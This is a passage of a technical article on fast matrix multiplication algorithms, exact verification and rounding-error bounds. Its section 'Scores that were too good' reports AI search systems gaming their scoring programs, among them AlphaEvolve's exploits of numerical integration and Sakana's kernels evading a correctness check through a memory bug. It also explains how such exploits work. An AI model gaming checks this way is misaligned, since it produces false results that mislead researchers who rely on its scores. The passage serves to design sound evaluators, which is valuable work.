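The rational algorithm fails modulo 6, but combining it with AlphaTensor's gives one that works. Adding a product with all coefficients zero to AlphaTensor's 47 gives both algorithms 48 products. Since a number's remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3 determine it modulo 6, each coefficient of the combined algorithm can be chosen to match AlphaTensor's coefficient modulo 2 and the rational algorithm's modulo 3, where 1/2 becomes 2. The Brent equations then hold modulo 2 and modulo 3, and therefore modulo 6. This doesn't help with 64-bit wraparound, because 2⁶⁴ has no odd factor other than 1.

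*Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* recommends storing versions of an algorithm with coefficients that suit the hardware, even when they take slightly more multiplications than the version with the fewest.

### Methods that need commuting entries

Every method in the table keeps entries of A to the left of entries of B, which allows it to multiply blocks. Some methods need only 46 products for 4×4 matrices but do not keep this order, so they fail for blocks even though they are correct for numbers. Abraham Waksman published one in 1970 that divides by 2, and Andreas Rosowski found one in 2019 that works without the division.

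Both build on an identity that Winograd published in 1968:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

This identity uses three products in place of two, but two of the three can be reused when the x's come from a row of A and the y's from a column of B, because x₁x₂ depends only on the row and y₁y₂ only on the column. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries of C needs two products that mix x's and y's, which makes 32. The four rows and four columns need two products each, which adds 16 for a total of 48. So Winograd's identity already gave 48 products for 4×4 matrices of numbers in 1968, and Waksman then reduced that to 46.

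Multiplying out the mixed product shows where the order goes wrong:

(x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) = x₁x₂ + x₁y₁ + y₂x₂ + y₂y₁.

The identity produces y₂x₂ where the correct answer has x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but can differ for matrix blocks. For example, let x₁ and y₁ be zero, let x₂ be the 2×2 matrix with a single 1 in its top right corner, and let y₂ be the one with a single 1 in its bottom left corner. The correct answer, x₂y₂, has a 1 in the top left corner, but the identity gives y₂x₂, which has a 1 in the bottom right.

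A program can hide this problem, but an algorithm written as L, R and P can't, because each factor contains entries of only one matrix. The simplest test is to replace the numbers in the program's input with small random matrices and check whether the output still agrees with the definition. A symbolic check has to treat ab and ba as different terms, which many algebra systems don't do by default.

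If the 46-product methods worked on blocks, they would lower the exponent of n to log₄ 46 ≈ 2.762, compared with 2.792 for 48 products, and multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices would take 205,962,976 multiplications. They can still handle the last level of a recursion, where the blocks are single numbers. Using 48 products at the first four levels and 46 at the fifth takes 244,187,136 multiplications, about 4 percent fewer than using 48 throughout.

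## Checking that the result is exact and that the scoring program was sound

The checks on number systems start from exact coefficients such as 1/2 or i. A numerical search produces decimals such as 0.4999987, so someone has to work out which exact number, if any, each decimal approximates. The scoring program that accepted the decimals also needs checking, because a search can raise its score through a mistake in that program as readily as through a real improvement.

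### Turning decimals into exact coefficients

Once a numerical search like Brent's has made the error in the equations tiny, the obvious next step is to round each decimal in L, R and P to the nearest simple number. The equations then have to be evaluated again in exact arithmetic, because rounding can ruin a good solution.

Strassen's third product, M₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), shows how. Multiplying its row of L by 1.37 and dividing its row of R by 1.37 changes nothing, so a search is just as likely to return

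(1.37 a₁₁)(0.72993 b₁₂ − 0.72993 b₂₂).

Rounding to the nearest half gives (1.5 a₁₁)(0.5 b₁₂ − 0.5 b₂₂), which is three quarters of M₃, so both entries of C that use M₃ are wrong. There are infinitely many such rescalings and infinitely many changes of basis, so most numerical solutions contain no recognisable numbers. The search has to move toward simple coefficients before rounding.

AlphaEvolve's prompt asked the language models, in ordinary English, for solutions close to whole numbers. The optimiser that Novikov and colleagues published also has a "discretization loss", which measures how far the coefficients are from the nearest half-integers and integers. Its weight starts at zero and rises during the run, so the optimiser can first look for any solution and then for one with coefficients near these values. The loss has a small flaw in how it handles complex coefficients. Its half-integer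 part uses the smaller of the distances for the real and imaginary parts, so it treats 0.5 + 0.3i as a half-integer. This may slow the search, but it can't cause a wrong scheme to be accepted, because the evaluator does its own rounding.

Rounding to halves also lets a computer check the Brent equations without rounding error, because the product of three multiples of 1/2 is a multiple of 1/8, and a computer stores small multiples of 1/8 exactly. If an equation fails after the rounding, it fails by at least 1/8, so any tolerance below 1/8 gives the same result as no tolerance. However, some algorithms have coefficients that aren't multiples of 1/2. The rational 48-product algorithm has denominators of 8 in its output coefficients, though halving its L and R entries and multiplying the output coefficients by 4 makes everything a multiple of 1/2. Smirnov's algorithm with √161 can never be put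 in this form. Perminov notes that solutions found by least squares often need fractions or large integers when made exact.

In geometry, the exact coordinates are often roots of complicated polynomials, and rounding the decimals doesn't recover them. Someone then has to prove that an exact solution exists near the decimals. For x² = 2 this is easy, because 1.4142² is less than 2 and 1.4143² is more than 2, so there is a solution between 1.4142 and 1.4143. A small error alone doesn't prove that a solution exists. For example, x = 0 satisfies x² + 10⁻¹⁰ = 0 to within 10⁻¹⁰, but the equation has no real solution.

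*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, includes approximate results that were made exact and others that still need a proof. AlphaEvolve found 593 non-overlapping unit spheres that touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The numerical overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough for a short argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. The paper also reports new spherical designs, which are finite sets of points on a sphere whose average equals the average over the whole sphere for every polynomial up to some degree. The evaluator accepted any error below 10⁻⁸ for these designs. Some of the sets, such as one of 198 points for degree 19, improve on the published records, but Georgiev and colleagues call them high-precision candidates and leave the proof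 that exact designs exist nearby to future work.

### Approximate algorithms and border rank

Sometimes the error can be made as small as one likes and there is still no exact solution. The smallest case involves four numbers, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, and asks for two results:

a₁b₁ and a₁b₂ + a₂b₁.

Three products are enough, but two are not. If two were enough, each would itself have to be a combination x·a₁b₁ + y·(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁). Its coefficients form a 2×2 table with rows (x, y) and (y, 0), and the combination factors into a single product only if the table's determinant, −y², is zero. Both products would then be multiples of a₁b₁, and a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ could not be computed from them.

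Two products do suffice for an approximation. Compute a₁b₁ and (a₁ + εa₂)(b₁ + εb₂) for some small number ε, and then take

((a₁ + εa₂)(b₁ + εb₂) − a₁b₁) / ε = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + εa₂b₂.

The unwanted term εa₂b₂ shrinks with ε. The border rank is the smallest number of products needed to approximate the answer arbitrarily closely. For this pair the rank is 3 and the border rank is 2.

On paper, ε can be as small as one likes. A computer that works in double precision keeps about 16 digits, so each product carries a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶, and dividing by ε magnifies it. If all the entries are about 1, the two errors are roughly:

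| ε | Error from the unwanted term | Error from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ |

The total error, ε + 10⁻¹⁶/ε, is smallest at ε = 10⁻⁸, where about 8 of the 16 digits are correct. At ε = 10⁻¹⁶, the computer rounds 1 + ε to 1 and the formula returns 0 instead of 2. Recursion makes the error worse because each level divides by ε again. With two levels, the best ε is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ and only about five digits are correct. Exact algorithms also lose accuracy to rounding, but their error has no term like 10⁻¹⁶/ε.

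More products can make the approximation exact. Averaging the formula's results at ε = 1 and ε = −1 gives ((a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) − (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂))/2, which exactly equals a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ but requires a third product. In a deep recursion, the number of extra runs grows too slowly to affect the exponent, so theorists can use approximate algorithms to bound ω.

An approximate algorithm can multiply 4×4 matrices with 46 products. It is different from the 46-product methods of Waksman and Rosowski, which are exact but fail when the entries are matrix blocks. An optimiser searching with 46 or 47 products can therefore push its error toward zero without getting closer to an exact algorithm, so a low error from such a search is no evidence of a record.

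The size of the coefficients is better evidence. In the small example, reducing ε makes the output coefficients 1/ε and −1/ε grow, and the two large contributions nearly cancel. Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) base a test on this growth in *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*. For each product, they multiply the lengths of its three coefficient vectors, then add the results to get a weight W. Rescaling within a product, like the factor of 1.37 above, leaves W unchanged. They prove that if the error tends to zero while W stays bounded, an exact algorithm with that number of products exists.

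They tried this on 3×3 matrices, where the rank is between 19 and 23 and the border rank is between 17 and 20. Since an approximate algorithm with 20 products is known, 22 products can also get arbitrarily close, but it is not known whether 22 can be exact. With 23 products, their refined solution reached a relative error of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ with W at about 76. With 22 products, the error fell to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, but by then W was about 630,000. As W grew, the error fell roughly as W⁻¹·⁰². This is close to the small example, where W is about 2/ε and the error is ε, so the power is −1.

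This suggests that the 22-product search was converging on an approximate algorithm. It doesn't prove that an exact one is impossible, since another starting point might lead to a solution with small coefficients, and only one of the seven initial runs with 22 products got a good fit. The method is even weaker for 4×4 matrices. It recovered solutions with bounded weight when started from slightly disturbed copies of a known 48-product algorithm, but never from a random start. So if it finds no 47-product algorithm, that is very weak evidence that none exists.

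### What a tolerance is worth in the 26-circle problem

Many scoring programs accept small violations on purpose. A popular test problem for automated search is to place 26 circles of any size in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The program must check 429 inequalities, four for each circle to keep it inside the walls and one for each of the 325 pairs to prevent overlap. The best known packing has 78 contacts, where an inequality holds with equality, and a rounding error in the last digit can make any of them appear to fail. Allowing a tolerance is simpler than handling these errors properly.

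Suppose the scoring program lets circles overlap each other or the walls by up to a distance t. Subtracting t from each of the 26 radii removes all the violations and lowers the total by 26t. With t = 10⁻⁶, an accepted score can therefore exceed the best valid score by at most 0.000026.

AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586276, using a checker with zero tolerance. ShinkaEvolve, a later system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, then reached 2.635983283. According to *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), the checker in that run had a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, while *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a paper on another such system, gives 10⁻⁷. The improvement of 0.00012 is too large for either tolerance to explain. The ShinkaEvolve team confirmed this by reducing each radius by 10⁻⁸, which made the packing pass AlphaEvolve's strict checker. They also ran a new search that used the strict checker from the start,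 and it reached 2.63597770931127.

The improvement over AlphaEvolve means less than it appears to, for a different reason. Georgiev and colleagues explain that DeepMind published a simplified packing with truncated values, chosen to secure an improvement in the third decimal place. Part of the margin by which later systems beat it therefore comes from that truncation.

Among the newest results, the tolerance does decide the order:

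| Packing | Sum of radii | Check |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | Zero tolerance |
| ShinkaEvolve, strict run | 2.63597770931127 | Zero tolerance |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run | 2.635983283 | Small overlaps allowed |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run with smaller radii | about 2.635983023 | Zero tolerance |
| *EvoDuet* | 2.635983084918461 | Radii reduced until every constraint is strict |
| *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound* | 2.635983084917607… | Exact fractions |

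The last entry comes from *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (2026), which has the most careful check of the group. It gives every coordinate and radius to 50 decimal places and treats each decimal as an exact fraction. It compares the squared distance between two centres with the square of the sum of the radii, because taking square roots would bring rounding back. All 429 inequalities hold in whole-number arithmetic. ShinkaEvolve's main score is about 0.0000002 higher, but its score is lower after the reduction that makes its packing valid. The paper doesn't claim that its packing is the best possible.

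*EvoDuet* (2026) is harder to judge. Its program shrinks the radii until no constraint is violated, but its total is still about 8.5 × 10⁻¹³ above the exact one, which is more than rounding in a 26-term sum would normally produce. Either the packing is very slightly better or the check missed tiny overlaps, and only exact arithmetic on the coordinates would show which.

### Scores that were too good

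Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid incorrect suggestions from its language models, but this holds only for errors that the evaluator can detect. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search found loopholes in the setup instead of real solutions.

Their first attempt at any problem went wrong in this way. They wanted a function f for which the overlap between f and a shifted copy of itself, ∫f(x)f(x + t)dx, stays large for every shift t from 0 to 1, compared with the square of the integral of |f|. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score. Numerical integration samples a function only at certain points, so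 a function can, for example, keep most of its area between them. If the program misses that area in the denominator, the ratio can grow without limit. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411, so a higher score had to be an error. The authors say that next time they would allow only step functions with fixed steps, which had worked well on similar problems. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so the program wouldn't miss any area between sample points.

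In another case the arithmetic was correct but the scoring formula was wrong. The task was to find the smallest possible density of triangles in a large network for each possible density of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the scoring program plotted each one as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better. But parts of the true curve bulge upward, and a straight line between two points on a bulge runs below the curve, through combinations of edge and triangle density that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its area came out smaller than the proven minimum. The researchers replaced the straight lines with bounds they could justify, drawing a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. The search then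 converged to the correct curve.

They noticed both errors because theorems already limited the possible answers. On a problem with no known bound, an inflated score would have looked like a discovery. A new scoring program is therefore worth running first on a solved problem of the same kind.

A surprising score can also be right. Researchers using AlphaEvolve on a problem about the roots of polynomials believed they knew the complete set of valid constants in a certain inequality, but its results indicated that the set was slightly larger. The researchers were wrong because they had overlooked the consequences of a condition that the roots add up to zero. They conjectured the corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

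Testing on a finite set of inputs can cause a failure that is harder to notice. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n×n grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. AlphaEvolve was prompted to find a method that works for every n, but the scoring program only tested perfect squares. The program it found is optimal for all perfect squares, including the competition's n = 2,025, where the answer is 2,112, but performs inconsistently for other values of n. The score would not have revealed this inconsistency, which the researchers found by running the program on all the sizes in between.

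Some of their other evaluators had protections from the start. For cylinders that must all touch one another, the evaluator required the contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100, because numerical errors far away could otherwise make nearly parallel cylinders seem to touch. For points and lines, they used whole-number coordinates and rational slopes, because a floating-point test can't distinguish a point on a line from one very near it. Searches for a function whose last change of sign comes as early as possible used either a fast floating-point checker, which they call "leaky", or a slower one in rational arithmetic. A leaky checker is reasonable during a search, when speed matters, as long as a reliable one checks the final result.

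*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* compares this to laboratory work, where many details of an experiment only become clear once it is under way. A scoring program that has been corrected several times is therefore not necessarily a bad sign, and is less worrying than one that nobody has tried to break.

### Sakana AI's kernels

When a candidate program is scored on running time, it shares a machine with the code that measures it. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside users soon found problems, including a kernel listed as about 150 times as fast that one user measured as about three times slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had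 found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It said it was strengthening the evaluation and revising its results.

Suppose a test computes the correct answer with trusted code, releases the memory holding it, and then gives the candidate kernel the same memory for its output. A kernel that does nothing leaves the correct answer in place, so it passes the comparison and is extremely fast. Filling the output memory with nonsense values before each run prevents this.

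The scoring program can also time a candidate incorrectly. A graphics processor usually accepts a command and carries it out later, so a timer that stops when the command has been sent doesn't measure how long the work takes. If every run uses the same input, the candidate can save its first answer and return it again. The timing code should wait for the processor to finish, use new inputs for each run and check the output of the run it has just timed. It should also run where the candidate can't alter it, preferably in a separate process.

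### How to re-check a result

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires results in mathematics and theoretical computer science to have either a proof of correctness that a computer can confirm without human help or certification by an expert. Anyone who has the coefficients of an algorithm or the coordinates of a construction can often do the computer check. The following steps apply to most cases.

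1. Save the object itself. A program that found a packing may find a different one next time, so the record should be the list of coordinates, at full precision. For a matrix algorithm, it should be L, R and P as exact numbers.

2. Write a new checker from the definition of the problem, without copying from the scoring program. A copied formula brings its mistakes along, as the straight lines in the triangle problem would have done. It also helps to use a different method. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of overlapping triangles with a small total area, they computed the area with a geometry library and then estimated it again by sampling points.

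3. Use exact arithmetic where possible. Fractions are enough for most matrix algorithms and for the 26 circles. Roots need one more rule. In Epoch AI's format, where t can stand for i, the checker replaces t² with −1 wherever it appears, so that (1 + t)(1 − t) becomes exactly 2.

4. Where exact arithmetic is impractical, use interval arithmetic. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds the limits outward, so the true value stays between them. An inequality passes only if it holds for the whole interval. The same principle of counting only what is certain gave a reliable figure for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits around the corners of a corridor. AlphaEvolve's object has an estimated volume of 1.84. By counting only the small cells that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the journey,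 the authors could guarantee 1.81, which is still more than the estimates of 1.7391 and 1.7699 for the two earlier candidates.

5. Test programs on fresh inputs, chosen after the search has ended. For a bilinear algorithm with fixed coefficients, a single test can be very convincing. If the algorithm is wrong and the entries of A and B are drawn at random from a million different integers, exact arithmetic will miss the error with a probability of at most two in a million. This follows from a standard bound on how often a nonzero polynomial of degree 2 can equal zero. With entries of only 0 and 1 the bound guarantees nothing. It doesn't cover programs that can recognise their inputs either, and for those the sizes and types of input should vary as well.

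6. Give the checker candidates that are known to be wrong. For circles, move one of a touching pair toward the other by 10⁻⁹. For timed code, submit a program that does nothing and another that returns its previous answer. Matrix algorithms allow a complete test of this kind. Changing a single coefficient in L adds an unwanted multiple of one product to the output, so the algorithm is always wrong afterwards unless that product was useless to begin with. The same is true for R and P. For 4×4 matrices and 48 products, a sound checker must reject all 2,304 altered versions, one for each coefficient. Repeating the test with changes of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ reveals any tolerance, including one that the documentation doesn't mention.

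## Calculating how fast rounding errors can grow

An algorithm can pass every exact check and still return inaccurate answers. Most programs that multiply matrices use floating-point numbers, and the computer rounds after every operation. The coefficients in L, R and P determine how much the rounding error can build up, and one can calculate a limit on it without running the algorithm.

### Rounding and two kinds of error bound

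A double-precision number has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. When the exact result of an operation doesn't fit, the computer stores the nearest number that does. In the usual model, the computed value is the exact value times 1 + θ, where θ can be any number between −ε and ε. The constant ε is the machine precision, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ for double precision.

Each rounding error is tiny compared with the number the computer has just calculated, but that number may be much larger than the final answer. On a machine that keeps four significant digits, 1 + 0.0012345 becomes 1.001, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.001. The subtraction is exact, but the addition had already discarded the digits 2345.

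Strassen's method can lose digits in the same way. Ballard, Benson and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication*, give an example in which z is a small positive number:

```
A = | 1  1 |     B = | z  1 |     AB = | 2z  2 |
    | 1  1 |         | z  1 |          | 2z  2 |
```

The definition gives c₁₁ = z + z, which the computer calculates exactly. In Strassen's formula, M₁ = 2(1 + z), M₅ = 2, and M₄ and M₇ are zero, so c₁₁ = 2(1 + z) − 2. In double precision, this formula gives 2.000178 × 10⁻¹² for z = 10⁻¹², which is correct to about four digits, and zero for z = 10⁻¹⁷.

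Multiplying from the definition satisfies a componentwise bound, which limits the error in each entry of C by the terms that make up that entry:

|error in cᵢⱼ| ≤ n · (|aᵢ₁||b₁ⱼ| + … + |aᵢₙ||bₙⱼ|) · ε.

If A and B have no negative entries, the bracket is cᵢⱼ itself, so every entry of the answer has a small relative error. Strassen's method satisfies only a normwise bound, which limits the largest error anywhere in C by the sizes of the whole matrices:

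largest error ≤ f(n) · ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ · ε.

Here ‖A‖ is the max-norm, the largest absolute value among the entries of A, and f(n) depends on the algorithm. Both formulas omit much smaller terms in ε². In the example with z = 10⁻¹², ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are both 1 and the error is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is well within the normwise bound. But c₁₁ is much smaller than 1, so the error is much larger relative to c₁₁ than it is relative to the norms.

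Scaling the matrices first can help. If a program divides each column of B by its largest entry, every entry of B in the example becomes 1, Strassen's method has nothing small to lose, and multiplying the columns of the answer back restores the right sizes. Ballard and colleagues also give a pair of matrices on which this does nothing:

```
A = | 1  z |     B = | z  z |
    | 1  z |         | 1  1 |
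```

The largest entry in every row of A and every column of B is already 1, yet all four entries of AB are 2z. The remedy here is to multiply the first column of A by √z and divide the first row of B by √z, then divide the second column of A by √z and multiply the second row of B by √z. Every entry of A and B then equals √z, and their product is unchanged.

### Why a fast algorithm can't have a componentwise bound

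Scaling improves the normwise bound but can't turn it into a componentwise one. Webb Miller proved in 1975 that any algorithm with a componentwise bound needs at least n³ arithmetic operations. Demmel, Dumitriu and colleagues cite this result in *Fast matrix multiplication is stable* (2006) to explain why they work with normwise bounds.

For bilinear algorithms, a short argument shows where n³ comes from. The componentwise bound on c₁₁ involves only the first row of A and the first column of B. Strassen's formula for c₁₁ also uses b₂₂, which cancels at the end. If the first column of B shrinks while b₂₂ stays at 1, the bound shrinks too, but the rounding error in (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) stays about the same size. For a small enough column, the error exceeds the bound.

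An algorithm with a componentwise bound must therefore compute each cᵢⱼ from products that involve only row i of A and column j of B, so no product can be used for more than one entry of C. Each of the n² entries needs at least n products, because fewer can't add up to n independent terms. The algorithm therefore needs at least n³ products. Strassen's method uses fewer even when applied for a single level, so it doesn't have a componentwise bound.

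### Error bounds from Brent to Ballard

Brent carried out the first error analysis of Strassen's method in 1970. Suppose that multiplying n×n matrices with it causes an error of at most f(n) · ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ · ε, and consider matrices of size 2n, whose blocks have size n. The factors of M₁ are sums of two blocks each, so their entries can be twice as large as those of A and B, and the error in M₁ can reach 4f(n). By the same reasoning, the error can reach 2f(n) in M₄, 2f(n) in M₅ and 4f(n) in M₇. The block c₁₁ combines these four products and can inherit an error of 12f(n). Rounding in the additions contributes another 44n, so

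f(2n) = 12f(n) + 44n, with f(1) = 1.

The solution is f(n) = 5.4 · 12ᵏ − 4.4n, where k = log₂ n is the number of levels. Without recursion, the corresponding bound is n², which quadruples when n doubles. For large n, Strassen's bound grows by a factor of slightly more than 12, so each level can make the error about three times as large as it would be without that level. Brent described this as losing up to two bits of accuracy per level.

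Dario Bini and Grazia Lotti extended the analysis in 1980 to other bilinear algorithms for square matrices. They assumed that the recursion goes down to single numbers and that the coefficients are powers of 2, which a binary computer can multiply by without rounding. They found that no version of Strassen's method with such coefficients has a lower error exponent than the original.

Demmel and colleagues included the rounding errors from multiplying by coefficients and allowed a different algorithm at each level of recursion. They proved that every recursive bilinear algorithm is normwise stable, meaning that f(n) grows no faster than some fixed power nᶜ. To reach a chosen accuracy ε₀, a program then needs about log₂(1/ε₀) + c · log₂ n bits of precision. For n = 1,024, the second term is 20 bits for the conventional method (c = 2) and about 36 bits for Strassen's (c ≈ 3.585). The 16 extra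 bits are inconvenient in practice but hardly matter in theory, because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of n.

They also proved that stable algorithms can have exponents arbitrarily close to ω. This holds whatever the value of ω, so rounding does not in principle rule out an exponent near 9/4. *Fast Linear Algebra is Stable* (Demmel, Dumitriu and Holtz, 2007) extended the result to essentially all other linear algebra operations.

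The theorem covers AlphaEvolve's algorithm too, since it is bilinear and exact. But "stable" is a weak description, because c can be any number. For a practical comparison one needs the actual growth at each level, and that is what Ballard and colleagues worked out. Their bound allows rectangular matrices and any number of levels ℓ, with conventional multiplication of the blocks at the bottom. For Strassen's method it is

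f(n) = (n/2^ℓ + 8ℓ) · (n/2^ℓ) · 12^ℓ.

With n = 1,024 and entries no larger than 1, the error in double precision is guaranteed to be at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ without recursion, 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with one level, 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ with two, and 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ with all ten. Practical programs use only a few levels, so the loss of accuracy is tolerable.

The analysis also uses the size of each coefficient, whereas earlier analyses multiplied the number of nonzero coefficients by the largest one. For one 26-product algorithm for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×2 matrix, which has several coefficients of 1/2, this lowers the calculated growth per level from 125 to 89. The improvement matters for the rational 48-product algorithm because some of its output coefficients are fractions.

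In *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed a factor proportional to the number of recursion levels from the general bound. For ten levels of Strassen's method, this lowers the bound from 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁵. Brent's original formula, which applies only to Strassen's method, gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. All three bounds contain 12¹⁰ and differ only in what multiplies it.

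### Calculating the growth factor by hand

The number 12 is the growth factor of Strassen's method, usually written γ. For any bilinear algorithm, first calculate for each entry z of C

g(z) = Σᵣ ‖L(r)‖* · ‖R(r)‖* · |P(z, r)|,

where L(r) and R(r) are the rows of L and R for product r. Then γ is the norm of the list of all the g(z).

The star denotes the dual norm, which is the largest value that a row of coefficients can produce from inputs of norm 1. The dual of the max-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For example, the row (1, 0, 0, 1) can produce at most 2 from inputs between −1 and 1. The other common choice, the 2-norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is its own dual, so the same row has a dual norm of √2.

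In the conventional method for 2×2 matrices, each of the eight products multiplies one entry of A by one entry of B, and each entry of C is the sum of two products. Every g(z) is 1 + 1, so the growth factor in the max-norm is 2. For Strassen's method, the rows of L and R give:

| Product | Sum for L | Sum for R | Product of the sums | Product of the 2-norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
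| M₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.414 |
| M₃ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.414 |
| M₄ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.414 |
| M₅ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.414 |
| M₆ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| M₇ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

All the output coefficients are 1 or −1. The entry c₁₁ uses M₁, M₇, M₄ and M₅, so in the max-norm g(c₁₁) = 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12. The sum for c₂₂ is also 12, while the sums for c₁₂ and c₂₁ are 2 + 2 = 4. The largest is γ = 12. Recursion down to single numbers takes log₂ n levels, and 12^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 12), or about n^3.585.

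The 12 matches the number of terms in c₁₁ before any cancel. Terms that cancel in the exact answer still leave rounding errors in the computed one.

Rescaling doesn't affect the growth factor. For example, doubling a row of L and halving the matching column of P cancel out in the formula. A change of basis generally does affect it, which is why algorithms with the same number of products can have very different error bounds.

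### What 144, 288 and 148 predict

Growth factors multiply when one algorithm runs inside another, so applying Strassen's method twice gives a growth factor of 12 × 12 = 144 for 4×4 matrices. Dumas and colleagues report a growth factor of 288 for their first rational version of the 48-product algorithm. By changing the basis again, they found a more accurate version, published in July 2026, for which they report 148.

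One product from the first rational version shows how 288 can arise. It multiplies (−a₁₃ + a₂₃ + a₃₃ + a₄₃) by (b₁₂ + b₃₂). The absolute values of the coefficients in these sums add up to 4 and 2, and the output coefficient is 1/2. The product therefore adds 4 · 2 · ½ = 4 to g(z) for each entry of C that uses it, equal to the total for c₁₂ in Strassen's method.

To see what the three numbers mean for a program, suppose that it runs a few levels and then multiplies large blocks conventionally. Each 4×4 level multiplies the bound by γ, but it also makes the blocks a quarter of the size, and the conventional bound n² is 16 times smaller for those. The guaranteed error therefore grows by a factor of roughly γ/16 per level compared with conventional multiplication throughout:

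| Levels of 4×4 blocks | Strassen's method twice per level | First rational version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 9.25 |
| 2 | 81 | 324 | 86 |
| 3 | 729 | 5,832 | 791 |

After three levels, the guarantee is nearly three decimal digits worse than the conventional one for Strassen's method and the 2026 version, and nearly four digits worse for the first rational version. The first rational version loses one more bit than Strassen's method at every level, because 288 is twice 144. After five levels, which reduce a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix to single numbers, its guarantee is 32 times worse than that of Strassen's method. The 2026 version's guarantee is only 1.15 times worse, so by this measure using 48 products instead of 49 barely reduces accuracy.

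However, 144 isn't the best that a 49-product method can do. Ballard and colleagues describe an improvement by Paolo D'Alberto that lowers it to 96. With the ordinary method at both levels, the values of 12 always fall on c₁₁ and c₂₂, so the worst entries of the inner multiplication end up inside the worst blocks of the outer one. Exchanging the two columns of the inner algorithm moves its values of 12 to c₁₂ and c₂₁. If M₁, M₃ and M₄ use the exchanged version and the other four products use the original, the top left entry of the block c₁₁ receives

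4 · 4 + 2 · 4 + 2 · 12 + 4 · 12 = 96

from M₁, M₄, M₅ and M₇, instead of 12 · 12. The other entries of the block c₁₁ also get 96, and no entry of C gets more. The number of products is still 49.

### How the choice of norm changes the ranking

The max-norm is the traditional choice, but Dumas and colleagues proved a bound that allows one norm for the inputs and another for the error. Their comparison covers all four combinations of the max-norm and the 2-norm. Each cell below gives the growth factor, followed in brackets by the exponent of n that it produces under full recursion. The exponents are directly comparable between 2×2 and 4×4 algorithms, but the growth factors aren't, because one 4×4 level is equivalent to two 2×2 levels.

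| Algorithm | Max-norm for inputs and error | 2-norm for inputs, max-norm for error | Max-norm for inputs, 2-norm for error | 2-norm for inputs and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 2×2 | 12 (3.585) | 6.828 (2.772) | 17.889 (4.161) | 10.453 (3.386) |
| Winograd's variant, 2×2 | 18 (4.170) | 8 (3) | 31.241 (4.966) | 14 (3.808) |
| More accurate variant of 2024, 2×2 | 17.48 (4.128) | 5.966 (2.577) | 27.705 (4.793) | 10.008 (3.323) |
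| First rational version, 4×4 | 288 (4.085) | 38.163 (2.628) | 1,032 (5.006) | 139.906 (3.565) |
| 2026 version, 4×4 | 148 (3.605) | 25.456 (2.335) | 515 (4.504) | 91.21 (3.256) |

Winograd's variant uses seven multiplications, like Strassen's method, and 15 additions instead of 18, but its error bound is worse in every column. The 2024 variant comes from *Strassen's algorithm is not optimally accurate*, by the same three authors. The claim in that title holds only when the inputs are measured in the 2-norm.

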